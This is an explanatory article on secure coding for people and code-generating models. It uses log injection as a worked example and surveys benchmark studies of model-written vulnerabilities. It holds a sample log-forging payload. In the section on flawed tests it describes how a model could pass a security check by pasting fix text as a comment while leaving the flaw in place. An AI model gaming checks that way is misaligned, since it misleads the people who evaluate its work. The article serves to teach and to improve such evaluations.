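# Teaching secure coding to programmers and to code-generating models

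## How insecure code arises, and what a security norm is

Secure coding is the practice of writing programs that keep doing what their owners intend even when given hostile input. Companies and universities have taught it to programmers for decades through courses, written rules, automatic checkers and code review. Around 2021, assistants such as OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot made it practical to write code with language models, which now produce a great deal of it. These models make many of the same mistakes as programmers, and the people who build and use them have mostly tried the same remedies, though it is not obvious that these work on models.

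Most of the mistakes are small. Log injection is one of the smallest, and it contains nearly everything a newcomer needs.

### A forged log entry

A log is a file in which a program records events, usually one per line, so that people can later reconstruct what happened. Suppose a server has to record every message it receives. Someone writes this Python function:

```python
def log_message(path, timestamp, msg):
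    with open(path, "a") as log:
        log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

The curly brackets mark where Python inserts the time and the message, and `\n` stands for a line break. If a user sends "hello", the log gains one line. An attacker sends this instead:

```
hello\n[2026-12-01 09:15:00] Received: shutdown confirmed by admin
```

Here too `\n` stands for a real line break. The program copies it into the file with everything else, and the log now reads:

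```
[2026-12-01 09:14:32] Received: hello
[2026-12-01 09:15:00] Received: shutdown confirmed by admin
```

Nobody sent the second message. One extra line at the top of the function prevents the forgery by deleting line breaks from the input:

```python
msg = msg.replace("\r", "").replace("\n", "")
```

The attacker's text then stays on a single line, where it looks odd but cannot be mistaken for a separate entry. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) gives the faulty string as typical of what models from many vendors still write.

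Administrators and auditors rely on logs to find out who did what, so a false line can mislead them. MITRE's catalogue entry for this flaw, *CWE-117*, lists covering an attacker's tracks and framing somebody else among the consequences. Forged entries can also mislead the anomaly detectors and security monitors that take logs as their input, as Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Logging*.

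### The vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. The function above has one. A weakness class is a type of flaw, with a number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Log injection, for example, is CWE-117. A separate list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), numbers individual vulnerabilities in particular products, so many CVEs can fall under one CWE.

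The sink is the place in the program where the attacker's data causes harm, which here is the write to the log file. The same omission at a different sink is a different weakness. If the line break reaches the header of a web server's response, the attacker can control the remaining headers and the body, which is HTTP response splitting (CWE-113). If unescaped input reaches a web page, the result is cross-site scripting (CWE-79).

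A secure-coding rule is a written instruction on how to avoid a weakness. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University publishes the CERT rules, and its rule IDS03-J for Java reads "Do not log unsanitized user input". Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of secure code generation, that a single rule such as "validate input" bears on many weakness classes (CWEs), while one CWE may call for several rules together. They also distinguish a CWE label, which names what went wrong, from a rule, which describes what to do, and this distinction matters for teaching.

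A static analyzer looks for weaknesses in source code without running it. It typically models how data moves through the program and searches for a path from a source, where outside input enters, to a sink. GitHub's *Log Injection* documents one such check for Python, which flags a web request parameter that reaches a call like `logging.info` without being cleaned. What an analyzer finds depends on which sinks it recognizes, so a check built around logging calls could well miss the function above, which writes straight to a file.

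A security test runs the program on an attack input and checks whether the attack works. It differs from a functional test in what it feeds the program:

```python
def test_functional(tmp_path):
    log = tmp_path / "app.log"
    log_message(log, "09:14:32", "hello")
    assert log.read_text() == "[09:14:32] Received: hello\n"

def test_security(tmp_path):
    log = tmp_path / "app.log"
    log_message(log, "09:14:32", "hello\n[09:15:00] Received: forged")
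    assert len(log.read_text().splitlines()) == 1
```

The original function passes the functional test and fails the security test. It would pass any number of ordinary functional tests, because the safe and unsafe versions write identical logs for every message without a line break. The root problem is that the flaw stays hidden until somebody attacks the code or tests it as an attacker would. Until then, the programmer and the customer see the code work, and a training procedure that scores a model's programs by functional tests gives the unsafe version full marks.

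### Counting insecure programs

Researchers who run both functional and security tests on model-written code report several related figures. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 80 pass the functional tests and 50 pass both. The working rate is 80% and the secure-and-working rate is 50%. The functionality-security gap is the difference between them, 30 percentage points. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that fail the security tests, which is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

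Counting vulnerabilities alone would mislead, since a program that does nothing is hard to attack. Patir and colleagues decline to report a standalone security rate for web applications because an exploit that cannot run against a broken server would make the server look secure. The conditional rate, which covers only working programs, can also mislead, because a method that breaks most of a model's programs can still score well on the few that work. Evaluations must therefore also report the share of programs that work.

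Papers write these measures as pass@k or func@k, where k is the number of attempts per task. If a model produces n programs for a task and c of them pass, the estimated chance that k programs drawn at random include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all k draws fail. With k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n, the plain share of successes, and the researchers then average over tasks. One attempt is closest to what happens when a developer accepts the first answer. A large k shows whether the model can produce a secure solution at all.

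### Four parts of a security norm

A security norm is the settled practice of applying secure-coding rules where they are needed, without being asked. It requires four things, and a programmer or model can have some without the others.

One is knowing the rule: that line breaks in logged input allow forgery. This is the part that courses and quizzes measure most easily.

Then the writer has to notice that the rule applies. Nothing about `msg` marks it as dangerous, and in a large program the path from source to sink can be long. A username may enter at registration, sit in a database for a year, and reach the log only when a login fails. The writer also has to notice when the rule doesn't apply. A fixed message that no outsider can influence needs no cleaning, and a logger that writes JSON, a structured text format, normally escapes line breaks itself.

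The one-line fix is harder to implement correctly than it looks. Python's `msg.strip()` removes line breaks only from the two ends of the text, so it leaves the attacker's in the middle. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake in a welcome page, where a model told to write secure code trims the whitespace around a username and lets hostile HTML through. Even GitHub's sample fix, which deletes `\r\n` and `\n`, leaves a lone carriage return (`\r`) in place, and on some terminals that character lets later text overwrite the start of the line. A fix can also remove too much, since deleting every line break would make Java's multi-line error reports close to unreadable. SEI therefore offers a logger that keeps the breaks and indents each continuation line by two spaces, so that no forged text can begin at the left margin. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)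 instead recommends, in its Python guide, accepting only usernames made of permitted characters and printing any rejected one with the line break shown as a visible `\n`.

Last, the writer has to do all this without being asked. The request was only to record incoming messages. People who ask for software seldom list the attacks it should withstand, and as Wang and colleagues argue, the average developer may not have the expertise to do so. A model that writes the safe version only after a reminder has the knowledge and perhaps the skill, but it lacks the norm.

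A knowledge-action gap exists when someone knows a security rule but writes code that breaks it. The remedy for insecure code depends on what is missing. More rule text may help someone who has never heard of log injection, but it will probably do little for someone who can explain it and didn't think of it while coding. A pass-or-fail verdict on the program can't distinguish these cases, which is Patir and colleagues' main criticism of the field's evaluation methods.

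Programmers depend less on the norm when their tools have secure defaults, meaning behaviour of a library, language or framework that is safe unless the programmer deliberately turns it off. In the public discussion under SEI's rule, David Svoboda, one of its maintainers, came to think that a logger that accepts forgeable input is itself faulty by design. A logger that neutralized line breaks on its own would be a secure default, and the author of `log_message` could then write a safe program without knowing about CWE-117.

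### Where habits come from

Programmers learn their habits only partly from formal teaching. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, complained that computer science graduates arrived at Microsoft without the training to write secure software, and that those who had taken a security course were more likely to have studied cryptographic algorithms than buffer overruns, the memory errors that attackers were using. Programmers pick up many other habits by copying code. A beginner who needs a log line finds one in a tutorial or elsewhere in the project, sees that it works, and keeps it. Analyzers correct some of these habits when a warning appears often enough for the programmer to anticipate it, and reviewers correct some by sending the code back with an explanation. Not every flaw comes from a bad habit. Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020),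 in *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, a study of entries to a secure-programming contest, treat simple slips and misunderstandings of security concepts as separate causes. A tool may catch a slip, but correcting a misunderstanding requires teaching or an interface that is harder to misuse.

A model first picks up coding habits in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and existing code. It learns to reproduce common patterns, so if most published log lines copy their input unchanged, the model learns to do the same. Developers then change the model by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, preferences or rewards. They might show it safe and unsafe versions of the same function. In reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, the model writes programs, an automatic grader scores them, and training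 makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This training does not discourage flaws that the grader misses. After training, a user can still steer the model through the prompt, with a general reminder, a specific rule or a safe example to imitate. Software can also block or discourage particular continuations as the model generates code. Finally, the model may work as an agent inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it read files, run commands and revise its work over many steps. The model can then receive an analyzer's warning or a failed security test while the code is still a draft.

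These stages resemble the human ones only loosely. Pre-training is something like years of reading other people's code, and feedback inside a scaffold is something like review. But a programmer who has been embarrassed by a reviewer tends to remember it on the next project, while a deployed model does not retain a correction after the session ends unless someone stores it for later prompts or trains the model on it. A change made in training reaches every user of that model at once, whereas a course reaches only the programmers who take it.

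### A short history of teaching people

The catalogues took shape in the first decade of this century. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a volunteer organization best known for its Top Ten list of web application risks. MITRE files log injection under "Injection Flaws" in the list's 2004 edition and under logging failures in the 2021 and 2025 editions. The CWE entry for log injection dates from a draft of July 2006 and drew on a taxonomy of security errors that Katrina Tsipenyuk, Brian Chess and Gary McGraw presented in 2005. Version 1.0 of the CWE followed in September 2008. The CERT standard for Java, which includes a rule against logging unsanitized input, dates from 2011.

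Microsoft tried to change how the whole company worked. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Michael Howard recalls a two-hour meeting with Bill Gates about vulnerabilities, which ended with Howard giving him a copy of the newly published *Writing Secure Code*. Gates sent his memo on Trustworthy Computing in January 2002. That year the company held a "security push" on Windows Server 2003, a concentrated round of code review and testing late in development, and in July 2004 it launched the Security Development Lifecycle, according to Steve Lipner in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. The lifecycle added security work to each phase of a project: threat models during design, coding standards and static analysis during programming, further review and testing before release, and a final review by a team independent of the developers. Everyone involved in building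 software also had to take yearly refresher training. Lipner and Howard reported that outsiders found fewer vulnerabilities in products that had gone through the lifecycle. Microsoft released it to the public between 2006 and 2008.

Static analyzers developed over the same period. By 2005 Microsoft had long used two of its own, PREfix and PREfast, and commercial vendors sold others that covered the published weakness classes. Fortify's check for this flaw is called Log Forging, which was also the title of the CWE entry until April 2008. SEI also lists checkers for the Java rule in CodeSonar, Klocwork and Parasoft Jtest. Coverage has never been complete. For the Python version of the same mistake, OpenSSF lists a check in GitHub's CodeQL but none in version 1.7.5 of Bandit, a free scanner made for Python.

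## How often code written by models is vulnerable

Two research groups tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 and got very different results. On the benchmark that Santos de Moura and colleagues used, 13% of the model's programs worked but failed a security test. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that 64% did. The groups gave the model different tasks and attacked its programs in different ways, and neither seems to have made a mistake. Most disagreements about how insecure model-written code is come from such choices.

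*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) found that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's programs were vulnerable. Papers still cite this figure, which adds to the confusion because it is out of date and describes an early model on tasks chosen for their security relevance.

### Reading the four rates

The 13% and the 64% are both functionality-security gaps. If 90 of 100 programs work and 60 also resist the attack, the gap is 30 percentage points, and the conditional vulnerability rate, which is the share of working programs that are vulnerable, is one third.

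The gap equals the working rate multiplied by the conditional vulnerability rate (here 0.9 × 1/3), so it can stay the same while both rates change. A weaker model that produces 60 working programs, half of them vulnerable, also has a gap of 30 points, even though its working programs are more likely to be vulnerable than the stronger model's.

A plain security rate is worse, since it rewards programs that do nothing. Wu and colleagues ran into this problem while building their benchmark. They tested 762 candidate tasks with a dummy agent that changed nothing. It should have failed every task, but in eight it did not, mostly because the service could not start and so could not be attacked. They removed those eight tasks.

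### Seven model families over three releases

Santos de Moura and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum studied whether models become safer from one release to the next. They tested three successive releases from each of seven model families. Google's and OpenAI's models are proprietary, while those from Qwen (Alibaba), DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Where a family included a smaller, cheaper model, the researchers tested that too, for a total of 32 models. Each model attempted each of 119 tasks 100 times, producing 380,800 programs.

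The tasks come from CWEval, a benchmark that Peng and colleagues published in 2025. The model receives a partial source file with a function's signature, a comment that describes what the function should do, and the libraries it may use. It then writes the body, which takes about ten lines on average. The function involves a security-relevant operation, but the comment doesn't mention security. Each task comes with functional and security tests, and together the tasks cover 31 weakness classes in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python.

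In every family, the newest flagship's first attempt was more often both working and secure than the oldest flagship's, but no family closed the gap between how often its code works and how often it is both working and secure. Among the newest flagships, this gap ranges from 13 percentage points (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The table shows how much each family's gap changed between its first and newest flagship, for one attempt and for fifty. With fifty attempts, the gap is the expected share of tasks on which the model finds at least one working solution but no secure one.

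| Family | Newest flagship | Change in gap, 1 attempt (points) | Change in gap, 50 attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M3 | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3.5 | −5.0 | not significant |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.2 | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 | not significant |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | not significant | −10.7 |

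Google's code became safer between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the gap between its working rate and its secure-and-working rate barely changed. The working rate on a single attempt rose from 69% to 94%, and the secure-and-working rate rose by about as much. The published figures imply that the conditional vulnerability rate, the share of working code that is vulnerable, fell from roughly 44% to 30%. The gap stayed about the same because this smaller share applied to a larger amount of working code.

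Progress was uneven in most families. OpenAI's gap shrank by about 20 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5 but did not shrink further with GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot all got significantly worse on the fifty-attempt measure with their middle release, then recovered. Qwen's middle release, a model specialized for code, was clearly the least secure of the three Qwen flagships on six of the 16 most troublesome weakness classes.

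In 13 of 22 comparisons between a smaller model and the flagship of the same release, the gap did not differ significantly. The smaller model had a wider gap in eight of the other nine. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro on a single attempt.

*Smarter, but Not Safer* (Cannavale and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with the same benchmark, followed four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama. The gap narrowed for the two proprietary families but not for Llama, which suggested that open-weight models were falling behind proprietary ones. The Bochum results suggest that the problem is specific to Llama, since all five of their open-weight families narrowed the gap on at least one of the two measures, and DeepSeek did about as well as OpenAI over fifty attempts. The two studies agree closely on GPT, whose gap fell from 0.36 to 0.14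 in Cannavale and colleagues' study and from 0.30 to 0.13 in Santos de Moura and colleagues' study.

### What stays broken, and what breaks again

Log injection (CWE-117) and HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) stayed near the maximum conditional vulnerability rate in almost every model, regardless of age or size. The header code checks the value's type but doesn't remove line breaks before assigning it. Among flagship models, only GPT-5 made substantial progress on CWE-113. More than half of its working programs were secure, though its successor lost part of that gain. Removing line breaks fixes both weaknesses in one step, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the high rates.

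Newer models reintroduced other weaknesses that earlier models had avoided. One CWEval task is to search a text for a pattern that the caller supplies. Older models wrote a plain text search. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treat the pattern as a regular expression, a notation for describing text patterns, and some regular expressions take extremely long to evaluate on certain inputs. The caller controls both the pattern and the text, so an attacker can tie up the server (CWE-400). The newer solution is more general and probably looks more professional, which may be why newer models write it.

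OpenAI's newest models also wrote code that reads past the end of memory buffers (CWE-125) in tasks where GPT-4o never did. Integer overflows (CWE-190), in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it, reappeared in Gemini 3.1 Pro's code after Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated them. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smaller new model, wrote less secure code than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 worst classes.

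These results for individual classes are somewhat uncertain because several classes have only one or two tasks, so a regression may reflect the peculiarities of a single function. The benchmark is also older than most of the models, so its tasks may have been in their training data. That would inflate the newer models' scores, which makes their continued failure on log injection stronger evidence of a real weakness.

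### Veracode's flat average

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, published in July 2026, found that the average model passed 56% of the security checks, compared with 55% in the company's first report a year earlier. More than half of the models in the new round of tests scored between 50% and 53%, and the best, GPT-5.5, scored 68%.

In Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), each model completes 80 functions from a comment, again without any mention of security. The functions cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weakness classes, with five tasks for each combination. The classes are SQL injection (in which an attacker's input changes a database query), weak cryptographic algorithms, cross-site scripting and log injection. Veracode then checks the code with its own static analyzer. The company also measures whether the code is syntactically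 correct, which it now almost always is, but describes no functional tests. The pass rate therefore measures only security, and a function that compiled and ignored its input would presumably pass.

In October Veracode (2026) announced its first meaningful gain, with the average reaching 62%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared the top score of 73%, one point above the best score from a year earlier. Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5 in November 2025, but the company presented the new score as breaking a record of 68%.

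The average is hard to interpret too. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, went through the October figures by weakness class:

| Weakness class | Pass rate, July 2026 | Pass rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

A gain of three points in one of four classes adds less than one point to an evenly weighted average, too little to explain a rise from 56% to 62%. Vonk also noticed that the 18 individual scores average 62%, while the four classes average only 50% and the four languages 53%. He suggested that the classes might contain different numbers of tasks. That seems unlikely if the spring design still applies, because it gives every class and every language 20 tasks.

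The July figures have the same problem. Their four classes average 49%, well below the headline figure of 56%. General-purpose models averaged 52% and coding models 51%, so the overall average can't be 56% if all three figures describe the same models. Perhaps the breakdowns cover more models than the headline does. The list of models also grew from 11 in July to 18 in October, so an unknown part of the six-point rise comes from adding stronger models.

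### Why the two pictures differ

Veracode's average has stayed flat largely because of the weaknesses it tests. Models already do well at avoiding SQL and cryptographic mistakes, but badly on the other two classes, cross-site scripting and log injection. A model that never made another SQL or cryptographic mistake, and improved at nothing else, would score (100 + 100 + 15 + 12) / 4, or about 57%. The average can only rise much further if models improve on the other two classes, and the Bochum researchers found no progress on log injection either. They tested 31 classes, which gave them more chances to detect improvement. For example, server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chooses, became less common in every model family they followed.

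The leading models in October scored 73%, or about 58 passes if Veracode kept its 80 tasks. At most 40 of those passes could be on SQL injection and cryptography, so the leaders must have passed at least 18 of the 40 tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection, compared with about six for the average model. Most of the extra passes were probably on cross-site scripting, since log injection scores have changed little anywhere. That would fit the Bochum results, which show a difference between vendors that an average over all models hides. OpenAI's flagship eliminated cross-site scripting on the CWEval tasks, while Qwen's models stayed at the maximum rate.

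Veracode's headline result also doesn't show how models change within a family, because it compares one list of models with another. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared each model with its own predecessors. Veracode's results are closer to theirs when only OpenAI's models are counted. Scores rose sharply with GPT-5 in 2025 but had risen no further by July 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored slightly below GPT-5. The Bochum team found nearly the same pattern.

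Veracode and CWEval also test different sets of languages, and each one's worst language is missing from the other. Veracode's worst is Java, at 30% in July. CWEval's worst is C, which had the highest conditional vulnerability rate for 27 of the 32 models.

The measured rate of vulnerable code also depends on how the code is checked. Santos de Moura and colleagues recount an example from SecurityEval, an early benchmark whose developers checked one sample of Copilot's programs in two ways. GitHub's analysis tool CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the programs, while people reading the same programs found it in 73.84%.

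An analyzer can also flag a safe program, for instance when the program cleans its input with a custom function that the analyzer doesn't recognize. A test that runs the attack would pass this program because the attack fails. Veracode's analyzer may be considerably better than CodeQL, but without a manual check of the same programs, an outsider can't tell whether 56% is too high or too low.

Veracode also sells the kind of scanner it uses for the test. According to Vonk, the October post concludes that a mid-priced model combined with Veracode's scanner beats a top model whose code nobody checks. Veracode's commercial interest is a good reason to want the weighting explained, but not to dismiss the findings, particularly on log injection, where a university group with nothing to sell used a different method and got much the same result.

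The choice of measurement method matters more for the newest models, because neither the Bochum team nor Wu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6-Sol. The lead Veracode reports for these two models is based only on static analysis.

### From single functions to whole projects

Asking a model for a ten-line function doesn't test most of what a programmer does. BaxBench, which Vero and colleagues released in 2025, has models write complete web backends, the part of an application that runs on the server. It has 392 tasks in six languages. Experts wrote exploits for the tasks, and the benchmark runs these against the live application. For example, in a task about converting ZIP files, the tests check for leaked secrets and for files that the attack has overwritten or deleted. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that, overall, the exploits succeed against around half of the applications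 that pass the functional tests.

Results inside existing projects are worse. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a July study by Ilya Kabanov of four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Some of the study's 200 tasks were isolated snippets, and others placed the model in open-source projects with a history of vulnerabilities. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but 24% to 36% of their answers were both working and secure. Checkmarx, another security vendor, paid for the study and says it had no influence on the tests or the conclusions.

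Wu and colleagues built their benchmark entirely from real vulnerabilities, 115 from public CVE entries and 35 from Java applications that security experts had worked on. For each one, they removed some of the code and asked an agent to rewrite it from a specification that describes only what the software should do. They did this at three scales, which makes 450 tasks in seven languages, covering 24 weakness classes. The smallest task is to fill in the functions that contained the flaw, typically about 90 lines. The middle one is to write the whole files containing those functions, and the largest is to rebuild a substantial part of the project, typically about 2,500 lines. Hidden tests then check whether the software works and whether attacks on it succeed.

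| Model | Working rate | Secure-and-working rate | Gap (points) | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 66.0 | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 64.4 | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 67.3 | 75.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 65.8 | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 55.6 | 75.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 74.9 | 82.0% |

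DeepSeek V4 Pro has the narrowest gap in this table, by almost nine points, because it writes fewer working programs. Its working programs are as vulnerable as those of GLM-5.3.

GPT-5.6 Sol has a gap of 13 points in Bochum and 64 here, probably mainly because of how the tasks were selected. Every task in this benchmark is based on a mistake the original developers made. When choosing among public CVEs, Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured those whose fixes touched many lines and files in large projects. They also ran an average of about seven security tests per task and required the program to pass them all. The results show how agents perform where mistakes are likely, so they do not mean that three quarters of all model-written code is vulnerable. CWEval and Veracode's test can't be used to estimate the overall share either, because all their tasks also involve a known danger.

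Models may also reproduce vulnerable code they remember from training. Security experts who examined 120 failed attempts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. This might explain why larger tasks were, unexpectedly, not less secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of secure, working code rose from 20% when it filled in functions to 31% when it rebuilt part of a project. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code is drawn to restore what was there, whereas an agent that designs a module itself also chooses its own checks.

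The benchmark has a possible conflict of interest because several of its developers belong to Alibaba's Qwen team. They used Qwen3.8-Max to help write the tests and specifications, then scored it alongside its competitors. Qwen3.8-Max ranked in the middle, so this does not appear to have helped it much.

### Tests can be wrong as well

Executed tests are more convincing than static analysis only if they attack the program. Wu and colleagues started from an existing collection of vulnerabilities with tests, and their experts found many of the security tests unusable. Some searched the source file for a keyword or an error message from the official fix, so a model could pass by adding a comment with the right text and leaving the flaw in place.

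The team rewrote the tests and then checked whether code that only looked fixed could pass them. They pasted every line of the fix into each vulnerable program as a comment and discarded any task whose security tests the program then passed. They also examined the scoring code of other benchmarks and found that a file-deletion test in SALLM, an earlier benchmark for Python, checks for an expected error message but not whether the protected file still exists.

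Even a sound test covers only the attacks that its writers thought of. A program that passes may still have other flaws, so a measured secure-and-working rate is best read as an upper limit on the true rate.

### Where agents succeed and fail

The agents in Wu and colleagues' tests did best on memory safety, where 34% of attempts were secure and working. The usual defence is to check the size or existence of something right next to the code that uses it, and careful programmers write such checks anyway. The agents almost never prevented information exposure (0.7%) or server-side request forgery (2.4%). To prevent those, an agent has to decide which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse, and the specification doesn't mention these decisions. Adding one sentence that asks for secure code helps most models considerably, but barely helps with these two classes.

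More effort alone does not fix this. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task and had the highest secure-and-working rate, while three of the other models took about twice as many steps and did worse. In one task the agents had to write a service that imports configuration files in YAML, a common text format. Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks of its own, none of which tried a hostile file, and in the process found and fixed a bug in the handling of corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it loaded the files with the library's default parser, which lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects on the server. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe parser and passed every test.

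The models fail on partly different tasks. Between them, the six solved 198 of the 450 securely, compared with 113 for the best single model, so a second model might catch some of the first one's mistakes. No model solved the other 252 securely. One of these comes from LocalAI, a program for running AI models on one's own machine. The agents had to restore a function that fetches whatever a given address points to, including files on the server's own disk. The official fix checks that the file is inside the folder for models. All six agents left out this check, so their versions would read any file on the server, including its list of user accounts.

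## Code from models compared with code from people

Wu and colleagues' benchmark can't show whether models write safer code than people, because the original developers had failed every task in it. That comparison needs a baseline that includes people who might have succeeded.

### Copilot on tasks that people had failed

In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) of the University of Waterloo ran a comparison with the same flaw. They started from a public collection of C and C++ vulnerabilities and kept those that developers had repaired with one continuous change to one file. They cut each file off just before the vulnerable lines and let Copilot continue. In 153 cases, Copilot wrote the same vulnerability 51 times, the developers' later fix 39 times, and something else 63 times. They concluded that Copilot is not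 as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities.

The study includes only cases in which the developer wrote vulnerable code, so the developers score zero out of 153 by design. It therefore leaves out every case in which Copilot would have added a flaw where the developer wrote safe code. The right comparison for Copilot is a second programmer given the same half-finished files, who would also have avoided many of these mistakes. The researchers checked Copilot's suggestions only for the known vulnerability and its fix. Of the 90 suggestions that matched one or the other, 57% were vulnerable. The other 63 may or may not be safe.

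Copilot may also have memorized some answers. In 66 cases its suggestion matched the original or the repaired code exactly, although GitHub had reported that Copilot copies long passages from its training data only about 1% of the time. Asare and colleagues found no definite proof of memorization. Any memorization probably helped Copilot, because most of these projects had published their fixes before OpenAI trained the underlying model.

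The study is more informative about which mistakes models and people share. Where developers had forgotten to validate input (CWE-20), Copilot never produced the fix. It did better on integer overflows and missing null-pointer checks, where it produced the fix more often than the flaw.

### Pairs of functions

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, avoided selecting for failure. They collected 507,044 Python and Java functions from public GitHub projects and paired each with versions that three models wrote from the function's descriptive comment. They scanned all of the functions with Semgrep, a static analyzer that matches code against known patterns. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) added C in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, bringing the total to 787,562 human-written functions. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 for Python and Java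 and gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model, for C.

The table gives the share of functions with at least one security finding and the number of findings per 1,000 lines. The per-line figures are estimates based on the published totals and average function lengths.

| Author | Python: functions flagged | Python: findings per 1,000 lines | Java: functions flagged | Java: findings per 1,000 lines | C: functions flagged | C: findings per 1,000 lines |
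|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 7 | 3.0% | 4 | 8.9% | 8 |
| OpenAI | 8.0% | 21 | 8.2% | 15 | 9.4% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 25 | 19.6% | 45 | 9.1% | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 17 | 6.1% | 14 | 6.7% | 11 |

In Python, Qwen's code looks as safe as human code per function but more than twice as bad per line, because its functions are much shorter. The choice of unit matters even more in C. Improta and colleagues report that human C code has more high-severity findings than any model's, 13,565 against 5,941 for OpenAI's, which is true per function. Per 1,000 lines, however, human code has about 1.8 such findings, OpenAI's 1.5, Qwen's 1.9 and DeepSeek's 5.8, so only OpenAI's has a lower rate than human code.

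Whether counting per function or per line is fairer depends on why the models' functions are short. Improta and colleagues think the models leave out error handling, edge cases and checks on parameters. If so, the short functions do less than the long ones, and counting per function favors the models. If the models have instead found a more concise way to do the same job, counting per line penalizes them. The researchers ran no functional tests, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

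The comparison is biased in both directions. The human code comes from popular projects, where people have often reviewed and repaired it, while the models wrote first drafts without seeing the project. But Semgrep can't flag a function it can't parse, which helps models such as Qwen, whose C answers were empty or malformed 16% of the time. Semgrep's findings also aren't necessarily vulnerabilities. About half the findings in human-written Python are missing checks for unusual conditions (CWE-754), a low-severity category.

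The types of finding are harder to dismiss. In Python, Semgrep flagged command injection (CWE-78), where an attacker's input becomes part of an operating-system command, 2,243 times in the human code and 13,419 times in GPT-3.5's, about six times as many in about half as many lines. It's fair to conclude that these models wrote riskier Python and Java than the people whose projects they were imitating, at least before anyone reviewed it.

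All of these models are old. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and their tools reported security findings on roughly a third. They chose those tasks because they were prone to problems, so this figure can't be compared with the 5.6% for human Python.

### Programmers with and without an assistant

Most people who use a model edit, reject or at least read what it writes. A randomized study can measure how secure the code is when a person and a model write it together, and two early ones reached different conclusions.

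In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues at Stanford gave 33 participants an assistant based on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002 and had 14 others work without one. Most participants were students, and all could search the web and had up to two hours. The table shows the share of answers that were secure and the share that were both secure and fully correct.

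| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Secure and correct, with assistant | Secure and correct, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string (Python) | 21% | 43% | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% | 6% | 21% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 24% | 43% |
| Format a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% | 0% | 7% |

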